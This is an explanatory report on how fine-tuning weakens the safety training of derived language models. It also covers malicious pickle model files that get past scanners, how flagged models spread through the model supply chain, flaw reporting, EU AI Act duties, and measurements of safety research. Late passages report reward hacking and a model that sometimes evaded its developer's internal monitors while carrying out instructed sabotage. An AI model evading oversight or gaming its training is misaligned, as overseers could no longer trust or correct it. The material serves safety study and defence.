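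The subject of the fine-tuning data can be an unreliable guide to how much a model's safety training will weaken. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and subject, and in 15 of them the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the original. Training on code cut the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points in a Qwen model and by 64.5 points in a small Llama model.

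Released medical models show similarly mixed results. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, two models fine-tuned from Qwen3 scored lower than their originals, with a drop from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety had worsened in three medical model families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) but improved in UltraMedical.

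These recent results all come from open-weight models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. It refused more often than the open models they tested, but fine-tuning could make the answers it did give more toxic. After training on Dolly, it threatened to kill a user for voting, which the original model never did. A test that only counts refusals would miss this. OpenAI has since released newer models, so neither this result nor Qi's can be used as a failure rate for its current ones.

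### When safety scores stay level or improve

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council got less alarming results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models, chose training settings by how well the models learned their task, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers usually became more common early in training and then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer.

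Most of their datasets were maths, science or reading tasks with short, checkable answers. Similar data seldom weakened refusals in Cao's experiments, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

Measured safety also depended on the test used. After training on maths, the larger Llama model gave fewer harmful answers than its original on one set of questions and more on another. Another model, trained on multiple-choice questions, had learned to answer nearly everything with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the reported loss of safety in such models is therefore a loss of the ability to write sentences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent.

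### What the fine-tuned model still detects

Fine-tuning might erase a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might leave that ability intact but stop it from triggering refusals. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions.

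At the last token of the user's request, the probes were still right at least 97.7% of the time in all 138 models. The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer, where models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests and the others kept 87%. The probes show that the information is still present, but not that the model uses it.

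In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied the final layer's activity from a safety-trained Llama model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer starts. This restored 96.9% of the original model's preference for refusing over complying. Starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the same fine-tuned model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less safety training.

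Both studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly disrupts the step from detecting harm to refusing. If so, repairing the model doesn't require reteaching it what is harmful.

### A faulty habit that fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning can also add faults that the base model never had. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec, a security model descended from Llama 3.1, with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. Both had to classify scripts written in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, as malicious or harmless.

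Fetterman altered parts of the models' internal activity to see which ones affected the decision. In Foundation-Sec, disrupting four components in one of its 32 layers removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious". Llama's decision depended on the same layer and the same earlier component, but was spread over more components. Foundation-Sec had therefore inherited the decision pathway from Llama, and its security training had concentrated that pathway in fewer components.

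Foundation-Sec scored 100% accuracy on a standard test, against Llama's 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the models had classified correctly, changing how the scripts looked but not what they did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts and Llama missed none. Foundation-Sec had learned to rely on particular command words, which were never varied in the standard test.

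These 19 faults are introduced rather than inherited, so repairing Llama would not remove them. However, the comparison uses Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, while Foundation-Sec's developers started from the pretrained version, so part of Llama's advantage may come from Meta's post-training. The misses also came from a few kinds of rewriting, most with only four examples each, so 19 out of 153 is not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

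When Fetterman prompted Foundation-Sec to judge each script's overall purpose, one group of misses disappeared, but misses in a different group of 43 scripts rose from 5 to 12. Fetterman also proposes a quick warning test, which removes a command word and checks whether the two models' confidence moves in opposite directions. The test correctly flagged one command in advance, but rewrites of that command account for only 4 of the 19 misses.

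### Robustness in image models

A derived model may also lose robustness to unfamiliar inputs. In 2024, *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* tested this by fine-tuning image classifiers on one of several related datasets, measuring their accuracy on the others, and repeating the process for each dataset.

Models pretrained on the largest and most varied data were the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust after it. Another version of the paper, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), limits this finding to small fine-tuning datasets. Such datasets are common, since developers with little data have the most reason to start from someone else's model.

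Two older training methods preserved robustness. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and learning without forgetting trains the model to keep its old outputs while it learns a new task. The remedies for language models use similar ideas.

### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still far above the model's original 5.5%.

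Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding the examples after fine-tuning. Ten examples cut unsafe answers to 0% in briefly fine-tuned models, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Most scores on general tests changed little, though one model lost 10.6 points in reading comprehension.

A model that refused every request that sounded dangerous would also score 0% for compliance with harmful requests. In a comparison by Seth and colleagues, one repair raised a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 13.6% to 99.1%, above the original model's 78.1%. They warn that their average does not separate appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. Developers therefore need to test models on harmless requests that sound dangerous too, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

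### Limiting or repairing changes to the weights

Training an adapter instead of all the weights helps preserve safety training for a while. In Guo's experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. It also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a careful developer would probably have rejected the fine-tuned model.

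With an adapter, the same 100 examples did no harm. But after 5,000 examples, 44.8% of answers were unsafe, while the knowledge score was still 65.3%. This case is more worrying in practice because the model looks fit for release.

Other methods protect the safety training explicitly. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original post-training and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If an adapter's changes point too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared two versions of SafeLoRA with an ordinary adapter. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

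| Model and task | Ordinary adapter | SafeLoRA, chosen for safety | SafeLoRA, chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 6.0% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Qwen 8B, maths | 76.8% / 7.0% | 71.0% / 5.1% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

On maths, a well-chosen version made both models safer with almost no loss of accuracy, or even a gain. On science, the small Llama model became safer but lost at least eight points of accuracy, and the Qwen model became both less accurate and less safe. The method gives developers no way to predict which of these results they will get.

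Newer methods vary as much in their results. *SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable safety adapter, which lowered the average success rate of attacks on fine-tuned models from 39.9% to 28.4% and left accuracy unchanged at about 90%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning can change the internal features behind refusals. In a test with harmful fine-tuning data, a Qwen model protected this way scored 63.5% on maths problems, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary adapter.

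Developers can try to patch a model after fine-tuning it. Seth and colleagues, who work for a company that licenses their software, trained a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, and its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A patch that moved some layers back towards a safety-trained model took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, with no loss of medical accuracy. But when they applied a cruder patch at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

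Retraining with a safeguard takes hours and needs the original fine-tuning data. In one comparison, the best such method raised refusals in a legal model from 51.9% to 93.6% and also improved its score on law questions, while seven others barely beat ordinary fine-tuning. The results come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks at another.

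### Who has to test again

Whatever the law requires, the organisation that fine-tunes a model has to repeat the safety tests, because it knows what the model is for and is usually the first to have the finished version. On a commercial fine-tuning service, the provider can also run general tests, but it may not know which mistakes matter to the customer's users.

General safety tests are not enough for a fine-tuned model because they can miss problems in its specific use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make a lending assistant, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about fair lending, however, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. That share was already high before fine-tuning, and the percentages are consistent with a test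 of only 24 prompts.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model's safety unevenly across languages, so a bank that serves customers in English and Polish needs safety test results for both.

An upstream safety report describes the model with the weights its developer tested. A downstream developer can use it to choose a base model and decide what to test, but not to predict how safe the model will be after fine-tuning. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data, changing only the random seed, compliance with harmful requests differed by as much as 26 percentage points between runs. A developer who retrains a product therefore needs new safety test results even if the base model and dataset have not changed.

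## Unsafe model files and fixes that do not reach derived models

Downstream developers have to download and load an open base model's file before they can fine-tune or test the model. Some file formats can run code during loading, so a malicious file can compromise a developer's computer before any testing begins.

A model's weights are numbers, so a file that stores them doesn't need to contain a program. But many developers save models with pickle, a general-purpose tool built into the Python programming language. Pickle can save almost any Python object because it writes a small program that rebuilds the object and runs when someone loads the file. That program can call nearly any Python function, including ones that pass commands to the operating system. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker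 remote control of the computer. Warnings about the format date back to at least 2011.

### Safer formats and loaders

In 2022 Hugging Face released SafeTensors, a format that stores a model's weights but no executable code, yet pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that in March 2025, 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% had no other format. Developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often keep the old pickle file so that older software can still load the model. A repository with a SafeTensors file can therefore be dangerous to someone whose program loads the pickle file.

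Developers can also open pickle files with a restricted loader. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has one that runs only a short list of approved functions. This is safer, but it blocks many legitimate files. Of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader could not load, and some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load.

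Scanners take the opposite approach and look for functions known to be dangerous. They miss an attack that uses an unlisted function or reaches a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built a model for each of these attacks, and both got past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner warned about a language model with more than a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to read the source code of the library behind it, which few users will do for every download.

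The tool PickleBall analyses the library that produced a model, automatically works out which functions a legitimate file from that library needs, and blocks the rest. In tests it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. The other 50 or so would not load, which gives a user who needs one of them a reason to turn the tool off.

### How far flagged models have spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched public code, software packages, derived models and applications for 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most of the flagged models they examined closely had files that could run code when loaded. The flags also cover unsafe operations while the model runs and backdoors built into a model's architecture,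 but not backdoors learned from poisoned data.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Code projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

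The derived models are concentrated in a few families. One image-recognition model has 100 of them, and the four flagged models that the study singles out account for 206 of the 419, so repairing a few base models could make a big difference.

One of the four is a small sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications. Developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four had moved from the old format to SafeTensors. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, though several had set off warnings.

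Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier's vulnerability may have spread to these models, but the shared format is weak evidence for that. Loading a pickle file runs a program in it that rebuilds the weights in memory. Saving the fine-tuned model then writes a new file with a new program, which normally leaves out any malicious code in the old one. Such code harms the people who load the original file, including everyone who fine-tunes the model. We can say for certain only that the 20 derived models have inherited a format in which someone could hide an attack. An architectural backdoor is more likely to be inherited in full, because fine-tuning changes the weights and usually leaves the architecture alone.

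### What a flag shows

A flagged model may never have been exploited, and its file may contain no malicious code. A program that names the model may also not load the unsafe file. The most frequently mentioned model in the study is a Hugging Face test model, which developers use mainly in automated checks. One of the study's examples of an established project that uses the sentiment classifier is Activepieces, a workflow tool. The classifier's name appears there in a TypeScript file, but pickle needs Python. The code probably sends text to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, in which case the tool's users never load the unsafe file.

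The researchers therefore examined Python code that uses 289 of the flagged models. They found 553 places where a program loads a model in a way that the model's flaw could affect. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code. They classed 261 of the 553 as unsafe because the developer had switched off a safety option or not set it. PyTorch has switched its restricted loader on by default since version 2.6, so some of the programs that don't set the option may be safe with an up-to-date version.

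None of the common coding patterns in the study included a check of where a model came from or whether its file had changed. The method picks out only the most frequent patterns, so such checks are rare but may still occur.

Other gaps make the figures too low. The search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. The count of derived models relies on a tag that names the base model, which developers do not always fill in when they upload a model, so 419 is a minimum. The number of flagged models is weak evidence of how many people have been harmed.

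### Where a repair stops

Converting a pickle file to SafeTensors is one of the easiest repairs, much easier than fixing a fault in the weights, because it leaves the weights unchanged and requires no retraining. Even so, 20 of the classifier's 24 derived models had not been converted.

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the first section fine-tuned version 1.0 of an open model, and its pharmacist discovers that the chatbot sometimes gives adult doses for children. The chain tests the base model, finds the same fault and reports it upstream. The developer retrains the model and releases version 1.1.

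Publishing version 1.1 on Hugging Face does not make the chain's chatbot any safer, because the chatbot runs on an altered copy of version 1.0's weights. The chain has to fine-tune version 1.1 on its customer enquiries and repeat its safety tests. If it used an adapter, it can attach the adapter to the new weights, but it still has to test the combination because it trained the adapter to work with the old weights.

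The chain knows about the fault, but a hospital that also built on version 1.0 may never hear of it, because the developer has no list of everyone who downloaded the file. The tags on Hugging Face cover only models that people have published and labelled. If the hospital has published its model and a clinic uses a compressed copy, the clinic has to wait for the hospital to update its own. If half of the developers updated at each step, the repair would reach only a quarter of the models two steps down.

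Products that reach a model through a provider's interface are easier to repair, since the provider can replace the weights on its own servers. This doesn't help customers who have chosen to stay on an older version, and customers who fine-tuned a model on the provider's service have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired one.

Sometimes a repair never makes it into a new version. Nguyen, Le and Babar (*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, 2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions among about 2.2 million posts on Hugging Face and GitHub, then read a sample of 753. Developers had concrete fixes for many software problems, but fixes for faults in models and data, such as harmful output or leaked private information, were scarce and often indirect.

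### How ordinary software handles the same problem

A typical program comes with a list of the outside packages it uses and their exact versions. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a public database can list the flaw under an identifier, called a CVE number, along with the versions it affects. Tools such as npm audit and pip-audit check the program's list against known flaws and warn the developer of any matches. The developer then installs the repaired package, usually without having to change their own code.

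Model developers have some of the tools that software developers use to manage flawed packages. Hugging Face advises them to pin a model, which means fixing the exact version that a program downloads. Pinning protects against an attacker who later replaces the file, but it also keeps out repairs. Software developers pin packages too, but an audit tool alerts them when a pinned version turns out to be flawed. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face displays warnings on a flagged model's page, but these don't reach programs that download the model automatically.

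They recommend putting the warning into the download software. Many frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so changing those would affect many programs. They also favour an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable record of what a model is made from, combined with vulnerability records that pass from a base model to its descendants. The download software could then alert the hospital in the example even if the upstream developer had never heard of the hospital.

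Such a record is only as reliable as the information people enter. *REEF* identified models derived from Llama 2 by comparing internal representations, and this method could reveal some undeclared descendants. Investigators would still need access to each suspected model, which they won't have if a company keeps the weights private.

The software system has its own failures. Disclosure through vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days, according to a figure cited in Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' discussions. When attackers slipped cryptocurrency-mining software into releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, developers used a public GitHub thread to work out what had happened. Many developers also keep using packages with known flaws for convenience. But developers can usually find out in minutes whether a program contains a flawed package, while they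 often have no way to find out whether a model descends from a flawed one.

### Reporting a flaw to every affected developer

Jailbreaks and prompt injections often work on models from several companies, so someone who finds one may have to report it to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The systems differ in which flaws they accept and what information they collect. One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

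Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the flaw reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The person who found the flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company, and many researchers did not know that some of the forms existed.

Most forms also ask for no product details beyond the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the version and how the person reached the model as well, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's application. A report with only the name would give an upstream developer little help in deciding whether a fault came from the base model or from someone's fine-tuning.

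Longpre and colleagues built a single form, FLARE-AI, to replace this repeated work. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. They designed it with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the question of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so the form is currently better suited to flaws that involve several upstream developers than to flaws that thousands of derived models inherit from one developer.

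*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send reports by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Downstream developers could do the same for the models they build on, and the upstream developer would not need to know who they were.

Attackers could also read reports that are shared more widely. Software developers often keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, then publish both together. If the developer of an open model publishes a flaw along with version 1.1, attackers also learn how to exploit every product that still runs on version 1.0, and those products may take months to update. But if the flaw stays secret, the developers of those products have no reason to update. A coordination centre could tell registered downstream developers first, but the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long once thousands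 of companies know about it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides some of this work between upstream and downstream developers. The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and the companies that put them on the market "providers". As the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out, a provider must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep that information up to date. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

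These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 mentions neither a deadline for adding a newly discovered fault to the documentation nor a notice to companies that already use the model. In the pharmacy example, the developer could update its documentation for version 1.0 without contacting the hospital.

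Many of the models that people fine-tune are exempt from this documentation duty because they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. A smaller open model can remain exempt even if it has thousands of derived models, although its provider must still publish a summary of the training data. The sentiment classifier probably falls outside all of these rules, since the Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as ones that can generate text, images or video.

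A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training computing power should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes and new training data. The one-third test comes from European Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

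Computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed grows roughly with the number of training tokens. Llemma had about a third as much further training as Llama 2 had pretraining, so it would be close to the threshold. At 200 tokens each, the 1,600 everyday examples that weakened Llama 3.1's refusals would total 320,000 tokens, less than a millionth of a trillion-token pretraining run. The threshold spares small companies much paperwork, but it exempts almost every modification known to weaken safety training.

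The Act will require more for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. An original provider can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from that rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

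None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates face no new obligations unless their design changes. If replacing a faulty base model counts as a design change, a company could incur new duties by making the repair.

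The rules also assume that each company has a clear role. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), an analysis of the Act, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex. A bank might build its credit model on a Chinese company's open model that a volunteer compressed and an American company then fine-tuned. The bank can sign an agreement with the American company, but that company may know no more than the bank does about the original training data.

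## How far safety research trails release, as measured

Documentation duties like those in the AI Act help only if somebody has found the faults to document. Many people say that safety research lags behind the release of new models, but they can mean different things. Some mean that the field puts far less effort into safety than into making models more capable. Others mean that people use products for years before anyone can repair a known weakness. Safety research can also lag in coverage, when researchers hardly study certain kinds of harm.

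These lags can occur separately. A field could devote half its papers to safety and still ignore how its products affect users, while a small field could solve the few most important problems. Effort is the easiest to measure because anyone can count papers.

### Safety's share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, trained a machine-learning model to identify papers related to AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The number published each year more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research was growing too.

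In 2026, another group had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, climbing especially quickly between 2023 and 2024.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found an even higher share. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities and classified 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety or reliability research.

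| Count | Years | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | All AI research with English titles and abstracts | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 55,794 accepted papers | Frontier models and misalignment, but not fairness or truthfulness | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | 9,439 papers on generative AI from 11 institutions | Safety and reliability, including bias | 12.5% |

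ETO's share is the lowest even though its definition is very broad. If 45,000 papers are 2% of the total, its database holds more than two million AI papers. Many of these must apply AI to other purposes, such as reading scans or forecasting sales, where safety seldom comes up, while the conferences concentrate on the models themselves. ETO's data also end in 2023, just before the share at the conferences jumped.

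The three figures therefore don't form a trend from 2% to 12.5%. Only the conference count measures how safety's share changed over time, and its 25-fold rise is partly due to a change in what there was to study. Few papers from 2019 will meet a definition built around frontier models, because such models hardly existed then.

Safety's share can also rise while the gap widens. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers among about 3,000 in 2019, and 999 among about 12,000 in 2026. For each safety paper there were more than 300 others in 2019 and only 11 in 2026. Yet the number of other papers grew from about 3,000 to about 11,000, so the difference between the two groups more than tripled. (The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.)

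The improved ratio is good news if defences work on most models, because one paper can then serve thousands of products. The growing difference matters more if every new model or training method needs its own study. The evidence on fine-tuning points to the second case, since the same model trained twice on the same data can end up with very different refusal rates.

### People and company publications

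Counting people might measure effort better than counting papers. A 2025 count used the websites of 115 organisations to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The total was about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy.

The estimate is too high in some places and too low in others. It lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one place and 40 in the other. It counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It counts 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, while someone who works there put the number at 18. It also leaves out many Chinese groups and anyone who studies safety at an organisation without "safety" in its description, such as an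 ordinary computer science department.

The conference data suggest that this last omission is large. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations that a headcount would include. The figure of 1,100 is probably much too low as a count of everyone who does some safety research. There is also no matching count of people who make models more capable, so we can use the figure to see that the safety field has grown, but not how far behind it is.

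*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, but falling steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

The fall may reflect more publishing about products such as Anthropic's coding tool, as the analysis acknowledges, rather than a change in how the company's researchers spend their time. The three companies are also hard to compare because a blog post isn't equivalent to an indexed paper, and none of these counts includes unpublished research. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep drop in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons.

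Safety papers made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers in the dataset and 12% of the universities'. So companies don't neglect safety in their published research, at least compared with universities. These percentages don't show which safety topics the companies study.

### What happens after release

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas in which a released product could do serious harm. The search matched 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' papers. The table shows six of the eight areas. Each institution gets credit for its share of a paper's authors, which reduces the totals to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

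| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Many of these papers are not about safety. In medicine, about 16 of the 62 papers (26%) that eleven leading institutions published in more than five years were about safety. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

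The search was crude, however. A paper counted as medical only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could easily have missed a study of the advice that chatbots give patients. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, where many tests of actual products appear. A hospital's test of a chatbot on its own wards would be in the sample only if one of the eleven institutions took part.

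Other parts of the study don't depend on those keywords. Strauss and colleagues had language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with released products. Only four papers in the whole database addressed moderation and filtering, even though filters provide much of a product's protection against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Products built on someone else's model are especially hard to study. A provider's own chatbot may have safeguards that are missing when another company reaches the same model through an interface. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many of those companies add their own safeguards, or how well those safeguards work. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing private details, covered people who used the company's own app but not its business customers.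 Outside researchers have even less data because they can't see the usage logs. An inherited fault could therefore appear in hundreds of products without anyone being able to count them.

The conference papers also cluster in a few topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 3 are mainly about biological risk and 9 about control, keeping a model from doing damage even if it is untrustworthy. None of the 17 topics is specifically about faults that pass from a base model to derived models, so the count doesn't measure how much work addresses them. A topic with few papers isn't necessarily neglected, because much safety research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts instead of conference papers.

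### From first description to repair

Measuring the lag requires dates, so the table lists six weaknesses with the year of an early, well-known account of each, although similar problems were known earlier for most of them. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, a boat in a racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

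| Weakness | Early account | In mass products | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2016 | By 2025 | OpenAI flagged related behaviour when testing GPT-6 Astra |
| Backdoors from poisoned data | 2017 | Unknown | No reliable way to find or remove them |
| Memorised private text | 2020 | 2022 | Post-training does not reliably erase it |
| Jailbreaks of chatbots | 2022 | 2022 | Difficult in the best-defended products, cheap in others |
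| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2023 | Much rarer in the best models, but no complete solution |
| Loss of refusals through fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | Still common with everyday data; repairs vary |

The product dates are approximate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, chatbots that read web pages became widely available in 2023, and OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning the same year.

Researchers knew about reward hacking and memorised text years before hundreds of millions of people used language models. They have studied backdoors for nearly a decade without knowing whether any popular product contains one. Jailbreaks and the loss of refusals came to light at about the same time as the products. In almost every case, companies released products before anyone had a complete fix, and none of the six weaknesses has one today.

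The table can't give an average delay because it includes only weaknesses that became well known. It omits problems that developers solved quickly and any that nobody has discovered yet.

Defenses can improve a lot without being a complete fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect prompt injections succeeded in automated tests, an 18-fold improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and these tests, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

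A new model can also cast doubt on a safety method that seemed workable. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour before it does harm. GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and when testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI disclosed these findings when it released the model, while it was still investigating what they meant.

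### The effort needed to break a safeguard

Some of the best evidence that safeguards are improving comes from experts who try to defeat them. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, experts look for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many different harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than 7 hours to break the later one.

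That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the two times aren't quite comparable. In the earlier test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while the expert in the later test had to invent a new one. The 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing the public attack, so the true improvement may be smaller.

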